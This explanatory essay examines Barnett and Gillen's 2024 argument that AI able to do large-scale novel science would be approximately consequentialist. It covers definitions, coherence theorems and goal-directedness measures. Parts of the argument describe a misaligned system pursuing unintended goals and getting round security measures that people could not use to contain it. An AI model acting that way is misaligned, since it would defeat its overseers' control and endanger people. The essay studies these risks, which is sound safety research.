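# Whether AI systems capable of large-scale novel science will be approximately consequentialist, and why that matters for safety

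## The claim and where it comes from

Some AI safety researchers hold that any AI able to carry out large, original scientific projects would be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour would fit the description of choosing actions because of the outcomes they lead to. If such a system were trying to cure a cancer and one approach failed, it would keep looking for others. Its choices need not be perfect, only good enough for it to succeed at work of that difficulty. The claim matters for safety because the system could be just as persistent in pursuing an outcome that nobody wanted.

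### The 2024 report

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) makes this claim as one step in a longer argument about the dangers of powerful AI. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of AI systems smarter than people. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) announced it as the work of "MIRI researchers", but according to a notice in the report, it represents only Barnett and Gillen's views, not those of MIRI or its other researchers. MIRI's own position is at least as grim. It calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt the technology's development, and its research leadership would put the probability above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. MIRI does not necessarily hold this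 position for Barnett and Gillen's reasons.

The two authors are fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but they think it likely that some sections contain mistakes, and plausible that such mistakes would change the conclusions dramatically. A reader who rejects one step can still read each later section as a claim about what follows if the earlier assumptions hold. The authors object to the way developers build AI now, but they don't think a safe research AI is impossible in principle.

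Many parts of the argument are older. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training can produce systems with goals of their own and does not specify those goals precisely. Joe Carlsmith set out a step-by-step case for existential risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Barnett and Gillen start from the work that people will want AI to do and ask what properties a system would need to do it.

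### How large the science is

That work consists of "hard tasks." A hard task has a vast search space, with enormously many things to try and very few sequences of them that succeed. People can specify it only by its outcome, and the obstacles along the way are novel and diverse. A task can be difficult for humans without being hard in this sense. Few people can multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, but a calculator can do it by following a known procedure, with no novel obstacles.

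The central example of large-scale novel science is the Manhattan Project, which took three years to design and produce the atomic bomb. Another is curing cancer. Thousands of people have worked on it for decades, and that is only a lower bound on the labour required. Barnett and Gillen also list the Human Genome Project, the Apollo Program, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the development of quantum mechanics, and all of modern microbiology, starting from the first observation of a microbe. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, because researchers need to make one discovery before they know what is worth trying next.

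Barnett and Gillen count an AI as "doing" such science if it makes human researchers obsolete or at least speeds them up dramatically, which they take to mean 30 times. At that rate a year of research takes about twelve days. People working at their old pace can supply only a thirtieth of the labour, which leaves 97 per cent to the AI. In an appendix they imagine a scientist who works twelve hours a day with an assistant that finishes four-hour jobs almost at once. She has to assign a new job every eight minutes to reach the thirtyfold speed-up. They infer that a system doing 97 per cent of the work could very likely do effectively all of it. This inference is weaker than the arithmetic, because the remaining thirtieth might be the work of deciding which problem to attack and how.

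Plenty of useful work falls outside the argument. Barnett and Gillen's example is relatively simple programming, which they think an AI can easily do well and safely. In their view, such a system cannot speed up research dramatically because it cannot design novel experiments, work out theories from data, or invent the concepts that a problem needs. In 2024 they counted GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, among the safe systems. But they expected AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, to be a hard task. If so, the argument applies directly to plans to hand that research to AI, such as those of OpenAI's Superalignment team at the time.

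They concede that difficulty is a matter of degree, and AI systems can now solve much harder problems than they could then. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, people using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

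If proving Fermat's Last Theorem is large-scale science, then proving the Riemann hypothesis almost certainly is too. But the Riemann work isn't a clear example of what Barnett and Gillen had in mind, because they define powerful AI as a program that performs hard tasks autonomously. The work took about six weeks, and by Alpöge's account in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he directed the search towards certain avenues while Claude proposed and developed arguments, with Claude far surpassing him in the final stages. The work also faced a narrower range of obstacles than a project that has to build and test physical things. Barnett and Gillen expected a mathematical AI to face the obstacle of communicating extremely complicated results to humans, and that obstacle remains. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that the proof still had no conventional, human-readable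 explanation.

### The basic terms

An outcome is a fact about the future that one can judge without knowing which actions led to it. A constraint is a requirement on the actions themselves, which one can judge without knowing the result. For example, having a chocolate cake on the table at six o'clock is an outcome, and a guest who arrives at six can check it without knowing whether the cake was homemade or bought. The requirements that the cook wash her hands and follow the recipe are constraints, and she can meet them even if the cake burns.

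Barnett and Gillen use baking to show that tasks differ in how far they depend on outcomes. A cook given exact instructions has little to work out, but one who is simply asked for a cake has to find the steps herself. Many tasks combine constraints with an outcome. In chess, for example, the constraints are the legal moves and the outcome is checkmate.

A goal here means a fairly simple description, in terms of outcomes and constraints, that we can use to predict behaviour, even in new situations. For example, if we know that a woman's goal on weekday mornings is to reach her office by nine without breaking the law, we can guess that on the first day the trains stop running, she will leave early and drive within the speed limit.

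For a commuter, reaching the office is probably an instrumental goal, one she pursues because it helps her achieve another, such as keeping her job. A terminal goal is one that somebody pursues for itself. It can be hard for an observer to tell the two apart. A man saving for a house and a miser both put money aside every month, and their neighbours may not see the difference until a suitable house comes up for sale and the first man buys it.

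Developers make current AI systems by behavioural training, in which they run the system, give feedback on its outputs and adjust it accordingly. In next-word prediction, a language model guesses how a text continues, and the training process corrects its errors. In reinforcement learning, the training process makes actions that earn a high score more likely. Both methods assess what the system produces, not how it produced it.

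Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those met in training. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve gets the same marks on a test of the table as one who understands multiplication, but only the second can work out 17 times 23.

### A claim about behaviour

In the claim about AI, "consequentialist" describes a system that chooses its actions for their outcomes. It does not refer to the ethical theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. A burglar who watches a house for a week and brings a spare crowbar is consequentialist in the sense used here, whatever he believes about right and wrong. A philosopher can defend the ethical theory and still do little planning in her own life.

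The claim is also compatible with many kinds of internal machinery. One can describe a chess program as playing to win without knowing whether it searches through future positions or has learned to recognise strong moves without searching. Barnett and Gillen make their claim about consequentialism at this level of description. They don't describe how such systems work internally, mainly because they expect the internals to be messy, as they are in humans and other products of evolution.

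Their wording does not always keep to this behavioural claim. At one point they call a goal "a representation inside the AI", although their list of definitions treats it as a description from which one can derive behaviour. When they discuss training, they suppose that the system stores some description of the outcome it pursues and contains an outcome-seeking algorithm, which may have constraints wrapped around it. These are claims about the inside of the system, and behaving as if one pursued an outcome does not establish them. A reader can therefore accept the behavioural claim and still doubt later steps that require more than that.

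The claim also varies in strength. Barnett and Gillen begin their discussion by saying that a system able to do hard tasks will be *capable of* approximately consequentialist behaviour. By the end, they hold that people should model powerful AIs as actually choosing actions, approximately, to produce specific outcomes. This is a stronger claim, because a system could be capable of such behaviour and rarely engage in it. The argument for danger depends on the stronger version, at least while the system is working.

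### The argument as a whole

Their full case has four main links.

1. **Hard research needs outcome-directed behaviour.** Nobody can list the steps or foresee the obstacles in such a project. A system that succeeds must therefore find its own ways round them, and its behaviour will be approximately consequentialist.
2. **Hard research needs learning along the way.** Barnett and Gillen's example is the Monte Carlo method, a way of estimating difficult integrals by random sampling, which they credit to the scientists of the Manhattan Project. An AI would likewise have to acquire facts and skills that its training did not supply. It would mostly have to decide for itself what to learn, since waiting for human direction would slow it towards human speed. Its capabilities would then change after its developers had finished training it.
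3. **Behavioural training does not fix the goal.** Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and come apart later. The system is therefore likely to be misaligned, which means that its behaviour fits goals that differ from its makers' intentions by enough to lead to bad results.
4. **A capable system with the wrong goal is dangerous.** Barnett and Gillen argue that people could not safely contain such a system while getting years' worth of research out of it, and that its success would be catastrophic for humanity. They rely here on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different terminal goals make the same means useful, such as resources and staying in operation.

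The claim about consequentialism links hard research to outcome-directed behaviour. It also partly supports the conclusion about danger, because a system that can get round obstacles nobody foresaw can probably get round some deliberate ones, including security measures.

The claim does not specify which outcome the system pursues. An approximately consequentialist system with the goal its makers intended would be what they had hoped for. For Barnett and Gillen, the danger is a system that pursues some other outcome and lacks constraints its makers meant it to have. They add that their claim allows for constraints, so a powerful AI need not act "by any means necessary". It would take separate arguments to show that training produces the wrong goal and that people could not contain the resulting system.

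Those arguments still depend on the claim, but only for the system's competence. Barnett and Gillen consider a system whose goal shifts in the middle of a long project, and they guess that it would most likely just break, and be neither capable nor dangerous. The shift becomes a threat only if the system can still do the hard task, and so is still competently pursuing something.

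## What "approximately consequentialist" means precisely

Barnett and Gillen use mutual information to distinguish outcomes from constraints. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one fact by finding out another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount we learn from finding out how a fair coin landed. If we already know something relevant, we count only what the new fact adds. For example, we can learn a good deal about the weather from a wet umbrella in the hall, but nothing more if we are already looking out of the window.

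### The two conditions

On their definition, a goal is an outcome if it satisfies this condition:

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a stands for the system's early actions, s for the later state of the world, and g for whether the system achieved the goal. The vertical bar means "given that we know", and ε is a small number. In words, once we know the later state of the world, knowing the system's early actions adds almost no information about whether it achieved the goal.

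The condition for a constraint swaps the roles of actions and results:

MI(s; c | a, early states) ≤ ε

Here c stands for whether the system kept to the constraint. Once we know what the system did and in what circumstances, we learn almost nothing more about c from the outcome. Barnett and Gillen's examples of constraints include always acting kindly and always following a particular procedure. They also count human reactions such as flinching and the fear of heights.

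Barnett and Gillen also draw each condition as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an outcome, one arrow runs from the actions to the later state and another from the later state to the goal. No arrow runs straight from the actions to the goal, so the actions matter only through the state they produce. For a constraint, arrows run to the goal from the actions and the early states, but not from the later state. A combined goal joins the two diagrams, and the system succeeds only if it meets the constraint and brings about the outcome. Barnett and Gillen think combined goals describe powerful AI more accurately than pure outcomes do.

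### A worked example

Suppose an AI is looking for a treatment for one patient and can follow research route A or B. An observer thinks it equally likely to follow either. Route A cures the patient with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.6, so the overall chance of a cure is 0.75. Let the later state consist only of whether the patient is cured.

If the goal is "patient cured", the later state settles whether the AI achieved it. Learning how the AI got there adds 0 bits of information about whether it succeeded, so the goal is a pure outcome.

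Now suppose the goal is "cured by route A". If the patient is still ill, the AI has failed whichever route it used. If the patient is well, the chance that the AI used route A is 0.45 divided by 0.75, or 0.6. An observer who knows only that the patient is well therefore has 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether the AI met the goal, and learning the route removes all of it. The patient is well 75 per cent of the time, so on average the route adds 0.75 × 0.971, or about 0.73 bits, which makes this goal partly a constraint.

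The same arithmetic gives the other figures in this table, which includes the plain constraint "use route A" for comparison.

| Goal | Bits the route adds once we know the result | Bits the result adds once we know the route |
|---|---|---|
| Patient cured | 0 | 0.72 |
| Use route A | 0.91 | 0 |
| Cured by route A | 0.73 | 0.23 |

The pure outcome and the pure constraint each have a zero in the expected column, but "cured by route A" has no zeros because it combines the two.

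But suppose the later state also includes the patient's medical record, which names the treatment. Anyone who knows the state then knows the route, so learning the route adds nothing. The figure for "cured by route A" falls from 0.73 to 0, and the goal counts as an outcome. "Use route A" also counts as an outcome, although it is plainly a constraint. We have changed only what we count as the state, not the AI or its behaviour.

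Barnett and Gillen partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they remark that the definition works better if the state covers only the facts about the future that are relevant to the goal, not the entire world. This helps when the goal is to cure a patient, since nobody needs the medical record to see that she is well, but not when the goal is "cured by route A", which makes the record relevant. The formula doesn't specify which facts count as results and which only show how the system got there, so somebody has to decide that beforehand. For most scientific projects, that decision is easy.

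The figures also depend on what the observer is unsure about. Barnett and Gillen suggest calculating mutual information from the point of view of an outsider with an approximate model of the AI. If she already knew that the AI always follows route A, she would learn nothing from seeing its route, and every goal would count as an outcome. If route A always worked and route B never did, she could infer the result from the route, and every goal would count as a constraint. The conditions distinguish outcomes from constraints only when she is somewhat uncertain about both the AI's actions and their effects.

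### Whether every behaviour fits some goal

The conditions distinguish between kinds of goals, but they don't specify when a system has a goal. It is easy to define having a goal so broadly that every system has one.

Decision theorists describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible result, with higher numbers for results the agent prefers. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each result by its probability. Suppose an orange is worth two apples to a woman and a plum is worth half an apple. Somebody offers to take one of her apples and toss a coin, then give her an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth 1.75 apples to her on average, so she should accept.

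Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that any system can be described as maximising expected utility. For any system, one can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if a is the action the system would take after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system scores 1 at every step, so it maximises utility perfectly. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility without having a goal in any ordinary sense.

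Shah was arguing against inferring goals from intelligence alone. A system could in principle predict the world very accurately and not use its predictions when it acts. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that follows from what people want from machines, not from any theorem about utility.

If "approximately consequentialist" meant only that some utility function fits the behaviour, the claim about research AI would be trivially true. Barnett and Gillen's definitions rule this out in two ways, and they need both. One is the restriction to outcomes. Shah's utility function rewards the robot's actions, and someone who entered the room an hour later could not tell whether it had twitched. "Twitch constantly" is therefore a constraint under the mutual-information conditions. Shah himself notes that talk of utility has more content when the utilities attach to snapshots of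 the world than when they attach to whole histories, though he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utilities would attach to snapshots. The restriction to outcomes also depends on how the state is defined, since twitching becomes an outcome if the state includes a film of the robot.

The other restriction is that a goal must be fairly simple and useful for prediction. For a complicated system, Shah's function is as long as the list of everything the system would ever do, and nobody can write it down without already knowing what is on that list. The restriction to outcomes is still needed, because "twitch constantly" is very simple but describes a behavior rather than an outcome.

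### The coherence theorems and their critics

An older and more ambitious line of argument is that a capable agent must have consistent preferences, because an inconsistent one would throw away things it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives an introduction to it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a customer who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The customer is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free change to onion and another back to mushroom, so he ends up with the slice he started with and is a penny poorer.

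The customer has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better for him in some respect he cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky claims that if an agent avoids such losses, we can describe it as having consistent utilities. His longer example is a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Suppose he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred. If he funds the transplant but not the training, he could save more people by moving the money. If he has made every such improvement, then, leaving aside options too large for his budget, his choices look as if he put a single price on a life, even though he may never have thought of one and might be horrified by the idea.

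Yudkowsky says explicitly that this does not prove the administrator must want to save lives. He assumes that the administrator wants something and shows what pursuing it without waste would look like. The pizza example similarly depends on the customer not enjoying changing his order for its own sake. If he did, the penny he paid would not be wasted. Yudkowsky's examples are therefore compatible with Shah's objection. Avoiding waste pushes a system that cares about certain results towards consistent choices about them, but a system's consistency alone gives us no grounds for thinking that it cares about those results.

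In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Shah with a weaker claim than the one he attacked, that a force can push systems towards having goals without guaranteeing that they end up with them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants Shah's logical point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. The weaker claim is more plausible, but the strength of the force depends on how AI systems are made and used. For example, developers who reward good results will tend to weed out strategies that undo their own progress.

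In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, went through the theorems that people usually cite and found none showing that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It is not about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes two of those axioms.

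Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People often don't meet this requirement. For example, a woman might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

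An agent with a gap in its preferences can still avoid being exploited. Suppose the woman holds the egg and a dollar. She is willing to swap them for the album, and to swap the album for the egg alone, but making both trades would lose her a dollar. Her preferences don't force her to make the second trade, and Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. Since she gave up the egg with a dollar, the rule has her refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects her against every trap of this type. It also never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades are coming, and she can think ahead. Yet she can't be represented as maximising expected utility, because her preferences are incomplete.

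The strongest objection came from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether traps like these show that rational preferences must conform to expected utility theory. In the online discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, he objected that once the woman has the album, the offer she refused earlier is gone and gives her no reason to turn down the egg. Thornley answered that he was asking what advanced AI systems will do, not what rationality requires, and that such a system might well follow his rule. That seems a fair answer for a prediction about AI, although it doesn't show that such systems are likely. Other participants thought the title overstated the case, since there are theorems about coherence even if their assumptions can fail. One asked who would be able to swindle a superintelligence.

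### Why the claim needs less than this

Barnett and Gillen do not base their argument on any of these theorems. They assume only that the AI can find actions that reliably produce particular outcomes despite many different obstacles. They say that if an AI avoids losses and collects every available gain, and continues to do so on new problems, people can usually treat it as an approximate utility maximiser. But they add that their assumptions about what the AI can do are not specific enough to establish this.

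This weaker assumption is compatible with Thornley's incomplete preferences. A research AI might have a preferential gap between curing leukaemia and curing melanoma, so that a small improvement in either prospect wouldn't settle which one it pursued. It could still be extremely good at curing whichever one it started on. The assumption also allows for a system that is sometimes wasteful or inconsistent. Barnett and Gillen point out that people often give up before they succeed, but humans have still been consequentialist enough to reshape the world. Choosing perfectly would take far too much computation anyway.

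They describe two ways in which a system can fall short of the ideal. First, it may recover from only a limited range of unforeseen obstacles, like a walking robot that keeps its balance when it is poked gently but can't get up after being knocked over. Second, it may weigh probabilities imperfectly when several paths lead to the outcome it prefers. To illustrate this, they imagine an AI that plays a series of lotteries for money to spend on its aims, and ask how well it avoids sure losses and takes sure gains.

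A system can be good at one of these and bad at the other. In the medical example, an AI that always picks route A and gives up if it fails will cure the patient 90 per cent of the time. Another AI misjudges the odds and starts with route B, but tries route A if B fails. If the two routes fail independently and the patient can wait, it cures her 96 per cent of the time, because both routes fail in only 4 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.1). On a long project with hundreds of obstacles, the ability to recover would probably matter even more. But judging the odds becomes essential where one bad choice ruins everything.

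Barnett and Gillen don't say how far along either scale a system has to be, except that it must be far enough to do hard tasks. This threshold can make the argument circular. If "consequentialist enough" means "consequentialist enough to do hard tasks", then any system that does hard tasks by pursuing outcomes qualifies by definition, and we learn nothing more about it. The claim that such systems are approximately consequentialist has content only if it implies something further. One such implication, which could turn out to be false, is that when the system meets a new obstacle about as difficult as those it has already overcome, we can predict what it will do from the outcome it has been pursuing.

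### Measuring goal-directedness

It would help to have a measure of goal-directedness that does not depend on whether the system finished a hard task. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much attributing goals to a system helps with that prediction.

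To calculate it, a researcher first chooses a utility function that the system might be pursuing. She then works out how systems of every level of competence would behave if they were pursuing it and were otherwise as random as possible. Finally she finds the level that best predicts what the real system does, and compares those predictions with blind guessing:

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | x) − log(1/n) ) ]

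The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each one, d is the action it takes, x is the information it acts on, and n is the number of actions open to it. A model system q assigns that action probability q(d | x). E is the average over what the real system does. When there is one decision, each model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β is the level of competence. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

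MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse and a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting model has β = log 2, which gives weights of 2 for moving towards the cheese and ½ for moving away, so it predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average natural logarithm of the model's predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 (one bit), the maximum here, so the 80 per cent mouse scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

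The measure has some properties that any such measure ought to have. A system that acts at random scores zero. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, so nobody can inflate it by changing the units. A system also scores zero for anything it cannot affect. For example, a mouse scores zero for pursuing sunny weather, even if the weather is sunny every day of its life.

Other differences do not affect the score at all. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding the cheese is just as predictable as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues note that this could be fixed by giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. It is harder to fix the measure's inability to distinguish between causes of the same behaviour. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that isn't very hungry can get identical scores, as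 can a mouse that plans its route and one that turns by reflex towards a smell.

The scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because a longer problem with more decisions gives a system more opportunity to display its aims, which raises the maximum score. For a cancer project, nobody could list the actions available at each step, let alone their expected utilities. MacDermott and colleagues tested their methods only in small-scale experiments.

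Often a researcher doesn't know which utility function to test. She may suspect that a system for recommending videos is influencing its users' tastes, without knowing in what direction. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to such cases by searching a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. But if the family includes functions like Shah's, which reward a system for doing whatever it does, then any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the maximum score, and the twitching robot would count as fully goal-directed. The researcher therefore has to restrict the family to outcomes worth knowing about, and MEG provides no way to choose those outcomes.

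A high score in one setting does not guarantee a high score in another. Suppose the cheese is always on the right. A mouse that follows the cheese and a mouse that always turns right will both get the maximum score for seeking cheese. Telling them apart requires moving the cheese to the left and measuring again.

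## Why hard research is said to require pursuing outcomes

Barnett and Gillen argue, in effect, that hard research keeps presenting new situations, so a system that keeps succeeding at it must be pursuing outcomes. A mouse that always turns right, by comparison, gets the cheese only while the cheese stays on the right. Nobody can list the steps to an unknown result, so people can specify success only by its outcome. The obstacles along the way are novel and diverse, so stored responses won't cover them all. Working out a response when an obstacle appears takes less work than preparing for every possible obstacle, and it still works on new kinds. A system that has overcome a hundred obstacles of some kind on the way to an outcome will probably overcome the next, so we can describe it as pursuing that outcome.

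### Specifying success

Barnett and Gillen suggest defining a cure for cancer as a treatment that removes all the cancer cells from a patient's body, leaves her other cells intact and does her no other harm. An oncologist could check whether a treatment met this standard without knowing how to find one. She couldn't replace the standard with a list of instructions, because anyone who could write the list would already have the cure.

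The claim that hard research requires pursuing outcomes fits some of its examples better than others. The engineers of the Apollo Program knew from the start that success meant landing people on the Moon and bringing them home. But the founders of quantum mechanics could not have described their theory in advance, and at most could have asked for some theory that explained their measurements.

Someone can complete a task defined by its outcome without pursuing that outcome. For example, a man walking his dog may trip over a buried coin that a newspaper has offered a prize for finding. But luck becomes a poor explanation as the search space grows. Suppose a project requires twenty choices, each among ten options of which only one works. Someone who chooses at random has one chance in 10^20 of getting them all right. A system that succeeds at such work must have some way of recognising which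 actions lead to success. It might have stored the right responses, or it might work them out.

### Obstacles nobody prepared for

The following examples come from Barnett and Gillen, with some detail added. They have little in common, but the successful responses all still lead to the desired result. An engineer building a fusion rocket has to test the steel, and if it's poor she has to renegotiate or change suppliers. A programmer trying to make code run faster may have to track down a strange hardware fault. A scientist may have to sort through a messy dispute about which data are real before she can choose her next experiment. If she lacks a skill, she can acquire it or find a route that doesn't require it, and the better choice may change when money runs short.

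A system that relied on stored answers would struggle with a long series of such obstacles, even if it had stored a great many. If it has a good answer for 99 per cent of them, and a project involves a hundred, the chance that it has an answer for every one is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. If it has answers for 95 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. These figures give the chance of finishing the project only if a single missing answer would stop it. Often it wouldn't, because researchers can go round an obstacle they can't remove, but they then have to work out how.

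Barnett and Gillen have in mind a rough scale of novelty that runs from copying training data, through finding strategies that nobody has played in the board game Go, to inventing special relativity from scratch. Stored answers may be good enough for work near the low end of this scale, but they are useless for inventing special relativity.

### The cost of stored answers

Suppose a project has twenty stages, and any of ten obstacles may arise at each. If the right response depends only on the current obstacle, a complete manual needs 20 × 10 = 200 entries. But the right response may also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a chemist may be unable to use the usual solvent at stage nine because of a substitution she made at stage three. If every response depends on all the earlier obstacles, the last stage alone needs up to 10^20 entries, one for each possible history.

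| What the right answer depends on | Stored answers needed for all twenty stages |
|---|---|
| The current obstacle | 200 |
| The current obstacle and the one before | 1,910 |
| The current obstacle and the two before | 18,110 |
| The current obstacle and all earlier ones | About 1.1 × 10^20 |

A computer working out a billion answers a second would need more than 3,000 years to fill the last row. A system that works out answers only for the obstacles it meets needs just twenty.

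Barnett and Gillen's argument is strong when early events affect what works later, and weak when the stages are independent. Much laboratory work is nearly independent of earlier events. For example, a technician can calibrate an instrument by following the manual, regardless of what happened last month. But choosing what to investigate depends on what everyone has found so far.

Preparing a manual in advance also makes more sense when the same problems recur. If the stages are independent, preparing all 200 answers takes ten times as much work as finding the twenty that one project needs. A system that finds twenty answers per project and keeps none of them will have done the same amount of work after ten projects, and the manual saves work on every project after that. People write manuals for repairing boilers because the same faults keep coming back. A discovery needs to be made only once,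 so a manual for making it would not be reused enough to save work.

The figure of 10^20 is an upper limit, however, because a short rule can sometimes cover very many cases. When a child adds two twenty-digit numbers, each digit of the answer can depend on every digit to its right, and there are about 10^40 possible sums. Yet she needs a table of only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carried 1, because the carried digit is all she needs from the earlier columns. She works out her answer on the spot, but by following a rule, without needing to consider what the sum is for.

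The impracticality of preparing every response in advance therefore shows that a system must compute its responses, but not that it must do so by working out what would lead to the outcome. Barnett and Gillen's second version of the argument comes closer to showing the second claim. A system that relies on prepared responses has none suited to an entirely new class of obstacle, however many it has stored. A system that stores the target outcome can try to understand the obstacle and look for a way past it. If nobody knows a rule for getting past an obstacle, it is hard to see how a system could choose a response except by judging which would probably lead to the outcome.

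People seem to plan by considering what their actions would lead to. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that cognitive scientists mainly model human planning as a search through a decision tree, whose branches are possible actions and their consequences. They add that in real environments people often have to simulate the outcomes of their options to choose well. This is evidence about how people make plans of several steps, not about how much of a scientist's work consists of planning.

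Barnett and Gillen acknowledge that their argument resembles one in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, about the conditions for mesa-optimisation. Training searches for a program that scores well, and mesa-optimisation occurs when the program it finds also performs a search. Hubinger and colleagues ask what training is likely to produce, whereas Barnett and Gillen assume that developers have somehow built a system that can do hard research and ask what that research requires. Their claim therefore depends less on the details of training, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce such a system.

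### From a hundred obstacles to the next

Barnett and Gillen infer that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates probabilities from a run of results, gives a sense of how strong this evidence is. Suppose we start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then watch a system overcome a hundred obstacles in a row. Under the rule, its chance of overcoming the next one is 101/102, or about 99 per cent, and its chance of overcoming all of the next hundred is 101/201, or about 50 per cent. We can therefore be much more confident that the system won't give up at the next difficulty than that it will finish another project of the same length.

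The calculation only makes sense if the new obstacle is of the same kind as the old ones, but the argument also requires the obstacles to be unlike one another. Barnett and Gillen's rocket example helps resolve this tension. They imagine an AI that handles many of the engineering problems in the same way, by proposing a design, building models to test what it doesn't know, and refining the design using the data. A nozzle and a fuel pump pose different problems, but the same approach works for both. A steel supplier's bankruptcy doesn't fit this pattern, so a hundred successful designs would be little evidence of how the AI would deal with it.

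When an AI overcomes a hundred obstacles to build a working rocket, the same work also helps it please the people who ordered the rocket. We could therefore reasonably predict that the AI will persist without knowing which of these two outcomes it is pursuing.

### Deciding what to learn

Sometimes a system can't work out a response because it lacks the necessary facts or skills. Barnett and Gillen illustrate this with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, the physiologists who discovered how moving ions (charged particles) produce electrical signals in nerves. To do so, they had to measure the voltage across the membrane of an axon, the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. Most axons are too thin to take an electrode, but some squid have extremely large ones. This fact made a new kind of experiment possible, which led to the discovery.

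A physiologist who wants to understand human nerves studies a squid's axon only for what it will let her find out later. If an AI decides for itself to read about squid for the same reason, it is choosing an action for its outcome, before it knows whether the reading will help. Self-directed learning, in which the AI controls what it learns, therefore strengthens the case that such an AI will be approximately consequentialist. The AI has to decide what knowledge would make obstacles easier to overcome, as well as overcome them.

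A human supervisor could make these decisions instead, but she would need to know what the problem required and what the AI couldn't yet do. Some knowledge looks useful only in hindsight. She could ask the AI what it should learn next, but if she agreed without understanding the problem, the AI would in effect be directing its own learning. She could still refuse an obviously dangerous request.

Her decisions would also take time. Suppose choosing what to learn takes up 5 per cent of the time in an ordinary project, and she still does it at human speed. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the project would go only 20 times faster, short of the thirtyfold speed-up that Barnett and Gillen have in mind. This is a good argument that a very fast researcher must direct most of its own learning, but it doesn't apply to a slower one.

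The squid example and Barnett and Gillen's mathematical example show only that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, not that one researcher decided everything that had to be learned. Somebody else had already described giant axons before Hodgkin and Huxley saw what the axons were good for. Newton and Leibniz connected differentiation with integration in the 17th century, but Bernhard Riemann gave integration a rigorous definition only in the 19th, after mathematicians had developed the theory of limits.

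### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares of MIRI reached much the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who had noticed that language models showed few signs of wanting anything, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, and claimed that this weakness and the apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

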